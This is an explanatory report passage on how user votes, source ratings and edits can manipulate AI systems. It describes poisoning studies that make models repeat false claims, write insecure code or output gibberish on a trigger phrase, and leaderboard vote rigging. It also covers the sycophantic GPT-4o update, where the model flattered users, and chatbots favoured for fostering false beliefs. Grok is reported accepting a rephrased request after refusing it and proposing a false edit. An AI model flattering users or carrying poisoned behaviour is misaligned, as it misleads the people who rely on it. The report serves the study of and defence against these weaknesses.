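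They used two open models, Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training changes. The published results come from Zephyr, with Qwen used as a cross-check. In the main experiments they trained on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them hostile and 1,800 from a public dataset. They then asked ordinary questions, without the wording that had drawn out the false statements.

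| False content | Choosing it on two-option questions | Producing it in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | No clear effect in the main tests |
| Fake financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No clear effect in the main tests |
| Insecure computer code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The models' scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores before releasing an update would have had no warning.

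The multiple-choice results show a smaller effect than the percentages suggest. A model that guesses at random between two options picks the false one half the time, so the 51% for the invented animal may mean that the votes left the model guessing, not that it learned that the animal exists. The 81% for fake news is well above chance, but the model already chose the false headline a third of the time before the attack.

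The attack on facts largely failed on open questions, which are mostly what people ask chatbots. The researchers tried training sets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them hostile, and the model still went back to its original answers. False statements appeared only when they used 10,000 examples and made half of them hostile, and then in 16% of answers. A company would probably notice if half of its training feedback were hostile.

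By contrast, only 200 hostile examples led the model to write insecure code, leaving out a standard security check in 60% of its free-form answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, the greater danger from hostile votes is that they strengthen existing faults, such as careless coding. Insecure code could also do more harm than a false story about an animal, because programmers may copy it without reading it closely.

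The attack was also much weaker under DPO. The researchers call its effect comparable, but they report 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers. They don't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. Either way, it is far below the result under KTO.

The researchers tested only the first step of the attack on a commercial system, OpenAI's GPT-5, which produced the false text 43% of the time. They could not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, and OpenAI may filter feedback in ways that outsiders cannot see.

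### Why honest votes may not dilute hostile ones

The number of hostile examples mattered more than their proportion when Hillel and colleagues tested whether a few bad votes have no effect among millions of honest ones, as developers have often assumed. Using the fake financial news, they mixed 100 hostile examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. This was only eight percentage points lower than in the main test, which used twice as many hostile examples at about ten times the share.

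They suggest this is because the honest examples were about other things. Someone who upvotes a good recipe does nothing to correct a false claim about the stock market. The hostile examples all pushed the model in one direction, and the honest ones did little to counter them. On a popular question, though, honest users would also see the false answer, and some would vote it down. The experiment had no such voters, so it probably exaggerates the danger more for common questions than for obscure ones.

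The test also covered a narrow range. If a company trained on 10 million ratings, 100 hostile ones would be one in 100,000, a share a thousand times smaller than in the test. The result makes it unsafe to assume such a small share is harmless, but it doesn't show that 100 votes would still work.

Research on poisoning has found a similar pattern at a much larger scale. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid misleading documents in their training data. The documents were meant to make each model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text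 as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The pattern also held when the researchers added harmful examples to the later training of existing models. The number of harmful examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This makes it more plausible that a fixed number of hostile votes could affect a large model, but a voter has a harder task than the attackers in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Those attackers wrote the bad text themselves (and might get it into the training data through edited web pages), whereas a voter can only rate what the model writes. When Hillel and colleagues put false examples directly into the training set, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of free answers. An attacker who could only vote had almost no effect on free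 answers about the same kind of claim.

An invented trigger phrase also makes poisoning easier, because ordinary text contains almost nothing about it that would contradict the poisoned documents. A voter who wants every user to see a false claim, however, has to overcome what the model has already learned about the subject.

Votes enter near the end of the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so there may be less training afterwards to undo their effect. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their attacks, but they did not test whether any of the attacks would survive the full process.

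Attackers can also supply complete pairs of answers, already marked as good and bad. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added such pairs to two public training datasets. The "good" answers praised or criticised a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They added 2,000 pairs to one dataset of 44,000. Before the attack, in about 31% of comparisons, the reward model preferred an answer praising the target to the one people had originally liked. After the attack, the figure was 95%.

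The reward model correctly predicted people's preferences on ordinary pairs about 72% of the time, the same as before. Baumgärtner and colleagues found the bad pairs hard to detect because the answers closely resembled genuine ones. Training the reward model and the chatbot on separate data made the attack less effective.

Their other dataset took its preferences from votes on Reddit, a discussion site. A developer who trains on such data depends on Reddit to keep out fake votes, and a voting campaign there could influence a chatbot even if its makers have never dealt with the campaigners.

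Newer models are also vulnerable to attackers who supply the training pairs. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success against two models that handle both images and text, with 2% of the pairs poisoned. But the attackers in that study crafted the pairs and picked the most effective ones, so it doesn't confirm that an attack could succeed through votes alone.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Votes can distort a model even when nobody is trying to abuse them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

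The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About three days after the rollback, OpenAI published a fuller, more cautious account. It said that changes to the use of feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data had each looked beneficial alone, but that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The ratings were therefore probably one cause among several.

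OpenAI's checks before release also relied on users' approval. The company had tried the update on a small number of users and measured their reactions, using evidence such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. These users liked it, but if people tend to upvote flattery, a flattering model will pass a test based on their votes. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

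Unlike the ten accounts that belong to one person, these voters were real, separate people who may have sincerely liked the answers. But their votes leaned the same way, so collecting more would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. Checks for fake accounts would not have helped either.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the user data look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called including thumbs-up data at all "risky". That may be too strict, since answers that get a thumbs-down are often bad. The episode is better evidence against using votes both to train a model and to judge whether it is ready.

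### What users reward

Later evidence from another company suggests that the problem extends beyond flattery. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations in which Claude might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over important personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

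The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Ratings were again above average where people seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent messages it had written, and often regretted it. Users apparently give low ratings when they notice harm, but someone who now believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

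The study can't show that users approved because of the harmful element. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who vote may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such behaviour. This selection did not much change how common harmful answers were, so the reward model did not have the strong bias found in the raw votes, but it did not correct the problem either.

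### How Meta uses thumbs

Meta limits the influence of votes on the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions of the model, explains why. Meta trained programs to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-up, but found these programs "unsuitable for direct optimization" because they rewarded the wrong things.

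Users seldom gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a sensible clarifying question, but did so when it later gave a concrete answer. The program therefore learned to rate long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the program learned to rate flattery highly. Approval varied with the type of conversation too, so the program could predict a vote partly by recognising a romantic role-play, without judging the answer's quality.

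Meta still uses predicted user votes, but only to help rank candidate answers for one part of the training. Its main signal comes from trained annotators who compare answers under written guidelines. Annotators can be biased or dishonest too, but Meta chooses them and can give several of them the same pair to see whether they agree. It can't run that check on a thumbs-up from a user's private conversation.

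Meta's reward model preferred the twelfth version in about 71% of comparisons, but engagement fell when real users tried it. Meta concluded that this rate should stay below 65% for later versions. A limit like this can reveal that a model has learned to exploit its scoring system in general, but it would probably miss a few hundred hostile votes about one obscure claim, because they would hardly affect the overall score.

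The reasons Nie and colleagues give concern bias among ordinary users, but some of Meta's precautions could also hinder an attacker. When the company selects conversations for training, it removes many that closely resemble one another and limits each AI character to 3% of the selection. If Meta applied the same rules to rated answers, a campaign that repeated one question hundreds of times would lose most of its votes before training began. An attacker could vary the wording, but that would take more work.

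### Votes that rank chatbots

Votes also help decide which chatbots people regard as the best. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt and two unnamed models answer it. The user votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. The site calculates each model's rating with the same kind of formula that reward models use, except that r belongs to a whole model instead of one answer. Developers have a commercial interest in a high ranking.

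*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) examined how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. The site hides the models' names to prevent favouritism, but models write differently enough that a simple program could identify a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. The researchers added dishonest votes to a copy of the site's records, which held about 1.67 million real votes, and left the public ranking untouched.

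Near the top of the table, moving a model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, depending on how close its neighbours' scores were and how many votes each model already had. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127 votes, less than 0.2% of the total. At the bottom, where models had fewer votes, 381 votes were enough to move a model up four places.

An attacker would have to enter far more prompts than votes, because the site chooses the models at random and the target model usually does not appear. In the simulation that raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place, the attacker entered about 206,000 prompts, or 66 for every vote. This makes the site more likely to notice the attack, since it can see which users enter many prompts but rarely vote.

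Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack similarly to how Selvam and colleagues did for Community Notes, but added the cost of building the program that recognises the target. With no defences, an attacker would need only one account and each action would cost almost nothing, so the main expense would be about $440 for that program. The site already had some protection against automated voting, so a real attack would have cost more.

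Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, limiting votes per account forces an attacker to use more accounts, and a test that the user is human adds a cost to every action. The researchers argued for these measures from their cost estimate and did not test them. They also proposed ignoring votes on prompts that somebody had used before, which would force the attacker to prepare a new prompt each time at about $2.20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise would then cost roughly $6,900 if the rule applied only to prompts the attacker voted on, or $453,000 if it applied to every prompt.

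One method tested for spotting dishonest voters calculates how likely a typical user would be to make the same series of choices, and flags people whose choices are very unlikely. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent. It failed to catch attackers who followed the public ranking in those cases, because their votes looked normal.

The researchers then simulated adding noise to the published ranking to make it slightly inaccurate. Attackers who copied it made the same errors, which made them easier to detect. But more noise also put more models in the wrong place, so protecting the ranking this way would make it less accurate for everyone who reads it.

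Any such test will also flag some honest people. The researchers set theirs so that about 1% of typical users would fail by chance, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 people in the data, and people with unusual tastes would fail more often. The average person had cast only three or four votes, too few to reveal much. The site could use the test to decide whom to check further, but failing it would be a poor reason to discard someone's votes automatically.

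Chatbot Arena's developers worked with the researchers on these defences and said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Huang and colleagues accept that no defence would fully stop a wealthy attacker, who could hire many real people to vote.

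## AI systems that let people downweight sources

People can also try to change which sources a chatbot relies on, instead of rating its answers. A search engine or a chatbot with web access picks a few pages out of millions to show or summarise, and several products let outsiders influence that choice. The damage a hostile rating can do depends mainly on how many other people it affects.

| Kind of control | What an attacker gains | What it costs | Who would notice | Closest earlier case |
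|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private: people set preferences for their own results | Almost nothing | Persuading each victim separately | Each user, by checking their own settings | Blocking or muting an account |
| Pooled: many users' signals change everyone's results | A critic or rival sinks for every user | Enough accounts or convincing reports to sway the decision | The operator; the site's owner may see only a loss of traffic | Mass reporting and review bombing |
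| Upstream: people edit the pages a model reads | Every model that reads the page may repeat the change | Making edits that survive the page's other editors | Those editors, but probably not the AI company | Coordinated editing of Wikipedia |
| Delegated: experts supply a list of ratings | Every product that uses the list changes at once | Misleading, recruiting or pressuring a few people | The rated outlets, if the ratings are public | The capture of Croatian Wikipedia |

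Organised editing and pressure on rating firms have both happened. Nobody appears to have documented an attack on private source preferences or on a pooled source rating in an AI product, so concern about such attacks rests on analogy with those cases.

### Private preferences

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people choose sites to see more often, but not sites to see less often. According to Google, a chosen site is more likely to appear in that person's Top Stories, a block of news results, where other sites still appear. In 2026 the company extended the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in its search engine. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* describes a label on links to the sites a user has chosen, not a change in which pages the AI reads. Users had picked more than 345,000 sites by then.

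Kagi, a subscription search engine, goes further by letting users block, lower, raise or pin a site in their own results, as described in its *Website Info & Personalized Results*. Kagi's AI assistant searches the web through Kagi Search, and a user's post on the company's feedback forum, *Bidirectional personalisation of Kagi search results*, reports that these rankings also apply to the assistant's searches. Someone who distrusts a newspaper can therefore keep it out of the assistant's answers to their own questions.

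An attacker who blocks that newspaper changes only what they see themselves. To hide it from 1,000 other people, they would have to persuade each of them to block it. Google accepts any site that publishes fresh content and encourages publishers to ask readers to choose them, so a site full of false stories can ask its followers to choose it. That may narrow what the followers read, but it doesn't affect anyone else, and they can reverse the choice at any time.

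This protection lasts only as long as the company keeps each person's choices separate. Search Engine Journal found nothing in Google's documentation to suggest that being a preferred source helps a site rank for people who did not choose it. Kagi publishes anonymous totals of its users' choices as a leaderboard. The most commonly blocked sites have included Pinterest, Fox News, Breitbart, Facebook and Quora, according to 404 Media's *Friendship Ended With Google Now Kagi Is My Best Friend*. If Kagi used those totals to rank everyone's results, the two conservative news outlets would rank lower because of who subscribes, even without a campaign against them. Pinterest's place on the list suggests that people block sites for being annoying as well as for being wrong.

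### Pooled ratings

Suppose that a chatbot's developer lets users rate sources, and uses the share of positive ratings as the chance that a relevant source appears in an answer. A local newspaper has nine positive ratings out of ten. Each month 50,000 people ask a question it could help to answer, and about 45,000 of them get an answer that draws on it. One hostile rating lowers the share from 9/10 to 9/11, so the number of people who lose the newspaper from their answers each month is

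50,000 × (9/10 − 9/11) ≈ 4,100

In a private system, the same rating would remove the newspaper only from the answers the attacker receives. Ten Sybil accounts would cut the share to 9/20, halving the newspaper's reach.

A national newspaper with 900 positive ratings out of 1,000 would lose only about 45 readers a month to one hostile rating. Pooled ratings are therefore most dangerous to small sources, which are sometimes the only ones covering a local scandal. Their readers are also unlikely to notice the loss, because people reading a chatbot's answer have no way of knowing which source is missing, whereas anyone who visits a deleted account can see that it has gone.

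Kagi's pooled system has a review step that the invented chatbot lacks. Any user can report a site for mass-producing AI-generated content, which Kagi calls "slop". According to Kagi's *SlopStop*, the company reviews every report individually, usually within a week. If it finds that a site is mostly AI-generated (typically more than 80% of its pages), it lowers the site in everyone's web results. If a site has less AI content, Kagi labels the AI-generated pages but doesn't change the site's ranking. Any user can also report that a site is mislabelled, which triggers another review.

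A false report takes a few clicks, but it achieves nothing unless Kagi's own checks confirm it. Those checks will sometimes be wrong, and Kagi acknowledges that AI content is becoming harder to detect. Several reports about the same site speed up its review, so a campaign can influence which sites Kagi examines first. If a group reported only its opponents' AI-written sites, accurate reviews would still produce one-sided results, as can happen with mass reporting. Users can track their reports in their settings, but the help page doesn't mention notifying the reported site's owner.

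In *Introducing SlopStop* (2025), Kagi announced plans to train its own detection software on the flagged sites and to give others access to the database. A wrong label could then spread to other companies' products and remain in some of them after Kagi corrects it.

### Grokipedia's AI reviewer

Readers of Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, cannot edit an article, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form. xAI's model, Grok, then accepts or rejects the suggestion, and an accepted change alters the article for every reader.

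At first, Grokipedia handled suggestions quickly and accepted most of them. The median suggestion received a decision in about three minutes, according to Tow Center data. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and two-thirds of its own, which had grown to more than three-quarters of all suggestions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined a larger sample of 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. Grokipedia had accepted 76.5% of those tagged as factual updates, but that figure apparently includes Grok's own suggestions, so it is not directly comparable with the 70% for people's suggestions.

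Neither analysis measured how many of the suggestions were true, which determines whether a high acceptance rate is a problem. Grok's own suggestions give some reason to doubt that most were. On 31 January 2026, it proposed adding to Elon Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although a batch released by the US government the day before mentioned him several times. People had also tried to bias entries politically, according to DiResta and Robertson's account of the Tow Center's data. There is no published figure for how often they succeeded.

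An AI reviewer may also respond to how someone words a request. techyes' *Grokipedia update editing mess*, an unofficial copy of a report by The Verge, describes a user who asked Grok to verify a claim in Musk's biography. Grok refused, then accepted a similar request with different phrasing. This is a single anecdote, but it points to a weakness that a simple calculation makes clearer. If Grok accepted a given false claim one time in five, and each rewording gave an independent chance, the probability of success within ten attempts would be

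1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Ten attempts at three minutes per decision would take half an hour. They would probably not be fully independent, since Grok might reject a claim for the same good reason each time. But a human reviewer would be more likely to remember the previous nine.

Few people took part regularly. Thirteen users made 42.6% of all human suggestions, nearly 40,000 in total, and the busiest submitted more than 8,000 corrections across 4,000 pages. Nothing suggests that these people were hostile, but this small group had considerable influence over which changes Grok evaluated, and a determined campaign could have had as much.

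Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggestions around 24 April 2026. By early August, 13,002 were waiting, including requests to record SpaceX's stock market listing in June. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the reviews stopped and found no change to the text. They don't know why the reviews stopped. They argue that junk submissions had not overwhelmed the process, because 97% of suggestions were tagged as factual updates. That is weak evidence, since someone submitting a false claim would also present it as a factual update.

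The freeze blocked new false suggestions but preserved any that Grok had already accepted. People with inaccurate biographies could no longer get them corrected. It also became harder to find out who had changed what. After a mass rewrite in March, the site's log relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected because the passages users had highlighted no longer existed, though in several cases the suggested wording was still in the article. An investigator looking for a campaign could therefore mistake a successful edit for a rejected one.

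### Editing what a model reads

Grokipedia's errors can reach people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in answers from AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million. *What did Elon change?* reports that 56% of the Grokipedia articles in its 2025 sample were derived from Wikipedia, and that these were on average 90% similar to the originals. If Wikipedia's editors remove a slanted sentence, it could therefore remain in a Grokipedia article that copied it earlier.

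In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) tried to measure how organised Wikipedia editing affects language models. They studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group that adds sourced information about animal welfare to articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. The group had made 125 edits on 115 pages. Its edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's policies, so the study concerns advocacy, not false information. Gnauck belongs to the group, and all three researchers are affiliated with animal welfare organisations.

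They ran three experiments on small open models from Meta. In the table, "advocates' text" means passages the group had added, and "other text" means Wikipedia passages on different subjects.

| Experiment | Measure | Animal welfare | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | Advocates' share of the five best-matching passages (50% expected by chance) | 68% | 52% |
| Estimated influence, Llama 3.2 1B | Advocates' passages among the ten most influential (5 expected by chance) | 10 in all five runs | 4 to 6 |
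| Further training, Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity after training on advocates' text, compared with other text | 8.4 compared with 12.4 | 16.1 compared with 11.4 |

The similarity experiment used 36 pairs of passages. Each pair came from a single article and contained one passage about animal welfare and one about something else, such as the company's history. Training on any text pushes a model's parameters in a particular direction. The researchers compared the direction for each passage with the direction for each of 170 questions, 80 about animal welfare and 90 about other matters involving the same companies and people.

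Pairing passages from the same article was a good precaution against the advocates' text doing well just because it came from better or more popular articles. But a passage about a supermarket's hens should match a question about those hens better than a passage about the supermarket's finances would. The result therefore reflects subject matter more than the power of an editing campaign. Oddly, the other passages did no better than chance on the general questions, though these were closer to their own subjects. Perhaps each covered too narrow a topic to match most of those questions.

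For the influence experiment, Brazilek and colleagues trained the smaller model on 118 of the advocates' passages and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They traced the training backwards to estimate how much worse the model would have predicted each question without each passage, and repeated this with the passages in five different orders. The average difference in estimated influence between the advocates' passages and the random ones was 6 to 30 times larger for animal welfare questions than for general ones. The most influential passages tended to contain concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027, while brief statements of a politician's position had less effect.

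It was easier for the advocates' text to score higher in this comparison, because the random passages were not about animal welfare or the companies in the questions. An article about caged hens by a journalist with no link to the group might have scored just as well. Brazilek and colleagues accept that they need to test animal welfare text by other writers to separate the effect of the group's framing from that of the subject.

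The final experiment measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained on the advocates' text had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal welfare text, 32% lower than the model trained on other text and about 29% lower than the original model's 11.9. The researchers call the test text "held-out" in their abstract, meaning that the model had not seen it in training, but in their method they describe testing both models on the same two sets of text they had used to train them. Some of the improvement may therefore be memorisation.

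None of the experiments tested a chatbot's answers to users. A model can get better at predicting sentences about caged hens without its answers becoming more critical of the companies that keep them.

The larger gap is between these experiments and a deployed model. The advocates' passages made up half of the training set in the second experiment and all of it for one of the models in the third. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading commercial model. They compare a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with a small one trained on 1 trillion. They then assume that the larger model's developer gives Wikipedia three times its normal weight and uses it three times:

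15 / (1 × 3 × 3) ≈ 1.7

But the measured effects came from further training on a few hundred short passages, not from training on a trillion tokens. If the 118 passages averaged 250 tokens each, they would total about 30,000 tokens. Even counted nine times, they would make up roughly one part in 56 million of the larger model's training text, compared with half in the experiment.

The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that a tiny share of the training data can have more than a tiny effect. But their attack relied on an invented phrase, whereas a large model has already been trained on a great deal of text about supermarkets and hens. Brazilek and colleagues point out that news reports and campaigners' websites repeat much of what the advocates added, and argue that this reinforces the edits. A model might also have learned the same facts from those sources if nobody had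 edited Wikipedia. The paper's claim that the 125 edits have "already shaped" leading models goes well beyond its evidence.

A chatbot that looks up Wikipedia while answering is a more immediate concern. An edit could appear in its answer the same day, without being diluted by trillions of other tokens, but it could also disappear as soon as another editor reverted it. Brazilek and colleagues did not test this route. In both cases Wikipedia's editors are the main defence, and they have little reason to remove a true, well-sourced sentence just because an advocate wrote it. A company could add flattering facts about itself in the same way.

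### Expert lists

A developer can use source ratings from specialists instead of counting users' votes. Volunteers maintain English Wikipedia's perennial sources list, and NewsGuard sells ratings of more than 35,000 publishers. NewsGuard rates publishers' reliability using nine published criteria, and its customers include AI developers, advertisers and ordinary readers, according to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*.

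Sybil accounts are useless against such a list, but its mistakes spread further. If NewsGuard misjudged 1% of the publishers it rates, every customer would receive wrong ratings for 350 outlets. If two chatbot developers bought the same list, someone who doubted one chatbot's answer might ask the other and get the same answer. The second answer would look like independent confirmation, just as ten flags from one person look like ten complaints.

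A small team also gives an attacker fewer people to win over. Even without bribery or any plan, a rating firm could drift towards the views of its staff or its largest customers. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has said that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. Complaints from both sides do not establish that the ratings are fair. Equal average scores for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets would not establish it either, because the two groups may differ in reliability. A better test would have people apply the criteria to articles without knowing which outlet had published them.

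### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018, including its methods, its ratings data and the names of its customers. The agency was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from publishers on shared lists of "unsafe" outlets. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages. In January 2026 it asked the FTC to withdraw the demand, and it sued the following month.

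NewsGuard's complaint, published by FIRE as *NewsGuard v. FTC* (2026), describes the antitrust investigation as a pretext for punishing a news organisation. FIRE, the free speech group that represents NewsGuard, relies partly on a statement Ferguson wrote in November 2024, before he became chairman, that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. NewsGuard also said that responding to the demand had cost it more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

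In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson replied that NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands and that the others had not published the same kind of ratings, so the investigation would have included NewsGuard whatever it had published. He described his earlier statements as normal remarks about enforcement priorities, and noted that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed its work in response. These arguments are substantial, but Ferguson was ruling on whether his own words showed a wish to retaliate, so his order is best read as the FTC's side of the case.

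The more serious threat to NewsGuard came through its customers. In September 2025 the FTC approved a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard. R Street, which strongly opposes the FTC's conduct, reports that the first draft lacked this restriction. Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, sent the agency a 14-page comment asking for it. Newsmax may well have believed its rating was unfair, but by complaining to a regulator it helped restrict the use of NewsGuard's ratings without having to show that its own was wrong.

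In April 2026 the advertising companies Dentsu, Publicis and WPP accepted similar restrictions without admitting wrongdoing, as UPI reported. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court that the settlements had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made its position worse. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, a judge refused to block the FTC's restrictions while the case continued because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. Havas later settled too, which put all six of the largest US agencies under such orders. On 6 October, appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm to the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet.

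In August 2025 a judge blocked the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding that the demand was retaliatory. An appeals court left the block in place in October. The similarity between the cases makes NewsGuard's account more believable, but the ruling concerned a different organisation and does not establish the motive for the demand to NewsGuard.

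The FTC's concern about boycotts is reasonable. If the largest agencies all agreed to follow one list, an outlet could lose most of its advertising over a single low rating. But the April settlements also restrict an agency acting alone. It may not direct an advertiser's spending according to a publisher's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. A ban on agreements between agencies would have dealt with collusion and still let each agency decide whether to buy ratings.

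These orders apply to advertising agencies and do not stop AI developers from using NewsGuard's list. There appears to be no documented case of a developer dropping a source list under government pressure, so here too the risk to AI systems is inferred by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a developer that needed approval for a merger would have the same reason as Omnicom to accept such a condition. Its users might never learn why some sources had become more prominent.

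## Rate limits, account checks and reputation scores

A system that takes flags or ratings from anyone, unlike a specialist's list, has to stop one person from counting as many people. It can limit what each account does, make accounts harder to get, or give less weight to accounts with a bad record or no record.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many flags or ratings one account can send. If a threshold rule acts after k flags on an item, and each account can supply at most c of them, an attacker needs

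accounts = k / c

rounded up. Most sites accept one flag per account on each item, so a threshold of 30 requires 30 accounts. The cap is only as strong as the price of an account. At the $3 a month that Selvam and colleagues estimated for a phone-verified account on X, 30 flags cost $90, far less than on Steam, where each account has to buy the game.

A daily cap, by contrast, limits how many targets an attacker can hit but doesn't protect any particular one. Suppose each account can send ten flags a day and the threshold is again 30. A group with 400 targets, about as many as the Pakistani sellers had on their list, needs 12,000 flags. This takes 30 accounts 40 days, and finishing in one day would take 1,200 accounts. But the 30 accounts can still bring down any ten targets on the first day, so the cap doesn't stop an attacker who is after one journalist.

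The cap also has to apply to people, or at least something close to them. Blizzard's *Mass flagging abuse*, a staff post on the game company's forum, explains that the forum hides a post after a certain number of reports and sends it to moderators. The forum treats each game character as a separate account, so one player can flag a post several times by switching characters. Moderators can see who reported a post and each reporter's history, and they suspend people who do this, for longer each time. But the suspension comes after the post has been hidden, whereas counting all of a player's characters as one would have kept it up.

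No per-person cap on flags stops a large group of real people. E47, the Vietnamese group that reported government critics, had over 3,400 members, so one flag from each would have exceeded almost any threshold. Strict caps also hinder an honest volunteer who finds 200 spam posts in an afternoon. A site can raise the cap for people whose earlier flags its reviewers upheld, but that means keeping a reputation score.

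### Why account checks are never complete

Since the arithmetic depends on the price of an account, the obvious next step is to raise it. Douceur described the limits of this approach when no central authority vouches for identities. Such a system can test newcomers itself or accept those whom existing members vouch for.

Testing fails because resources are unequal. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit, he can pass the test at least ρ times. Suppose registration requires a puzzle that takes a cheap phone a minute to solve. A computer 1,000 times as fast can register 1,000 accounts in that minute. A harder puzzle doesn't change the ratio, and it shuts out the owner of the cheap phone first.

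Vouching is no better. If the system admits anyone whom q members vouch for, an attacker with q accounts can admit as many more as he likes. He may not even need those q accounts. If honest members check applicants at different times, he can get a different identity approved by each group of q. In a community of 10,000 with a rule of five vouchers, that gives him up to 2,000 identities.

Douceur concluded that a system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everybody checks all the identities at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of bad participants. No large website meets these conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil accounts completely, but notes that the authority must give each person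 exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for this.

Most sites rely on an outside authority for account checks instead of creating their own. When a site asks for a phone number, it depends on phone companies to keep numbers scarce, although they have no duty to do so and profit from selling more. Douceur warned about this kind of dependence. Some systems of his day identified machines by their internet addresses, and he noted that a planned privacy feature would undo much of the central control over addresses on which those systems relied.

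### What an identity should cost

A fee for each new account also deals with "whitewashing", in which someone behaves badly, abandons the account and returns as a newcomer. In *Network Economics*, a set of lectures on online incentives, Loiseau (2016) lists an entry fee as a way to prevent it.

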